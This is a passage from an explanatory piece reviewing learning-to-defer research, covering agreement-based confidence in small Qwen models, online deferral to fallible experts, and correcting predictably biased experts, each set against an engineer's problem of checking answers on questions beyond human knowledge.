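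The extra loss from having to learn the accuracies grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if every level is clearly above or below the threshold, and roughly with the square root otherwise. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in general. They tested their method with two small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 answers as the confidence level. On medical exam questions, agreement was nearly uninformative. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of their best method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the same policy was competitive with their standard method.

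The method treats each level separately and doesn't need the levels in order of accuracy, so the engineer could replace them with her four disagreement patterns. The system would then also defer unanimous questions until it had enough evidence that the shared answer was reliable, which would help it find errors that all the candidates share. But the model assumes that experts are always right. If they followed a human simulator, the system would treat their errors as correct answers and learn the wrong accuracy for each pattern.

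*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers experts who make mistakes, change in accuracy and are not always available. After each question, the system learns only whether the answer it used, its own or an expert's, was right. To keep learning about the other options, it sometimes picks one at random. Under assumptions about how well linear scores fit the problem, its total extra loss compared with the best fixed linear rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of questions, so the upper limit on the average extra loss per question halves with every eightfold increase in T. But someone has to check every answer, including the system's own.

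A wrong answer can also be useful if its error is predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. If it is always 3 degrees too high, its squared error is 9 and it may not be worth consulting, but subtracting 3 would make it very accurate. The paper's system chooses an expert and a correction formula before it sees the expert's answer. The size of the correction then depends on how far the answer is from the system's own prediction.

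Early losses can be misleading because they partly reflect a correction the system is still learning. A system that judged experts by these losses alone might stop consulting someone whose corrected answers would have been valuable. Montreuil and colleagues bound the total loss caused by unfinished corrections and judge experts more leniently to account for it. On four test streams, their method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged.

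For a yes/no question, the corresponding correction is to reverse the reviewer's answer on patterns where the reviewer is usually wrong. But Montreuil and colleagues assume that the true outcome becomes known after every round, as tomorrow's temperature does. On questions beyond human knowledge, the engineer never sees the outcome, so she can't learn from it when to reverse the answer.
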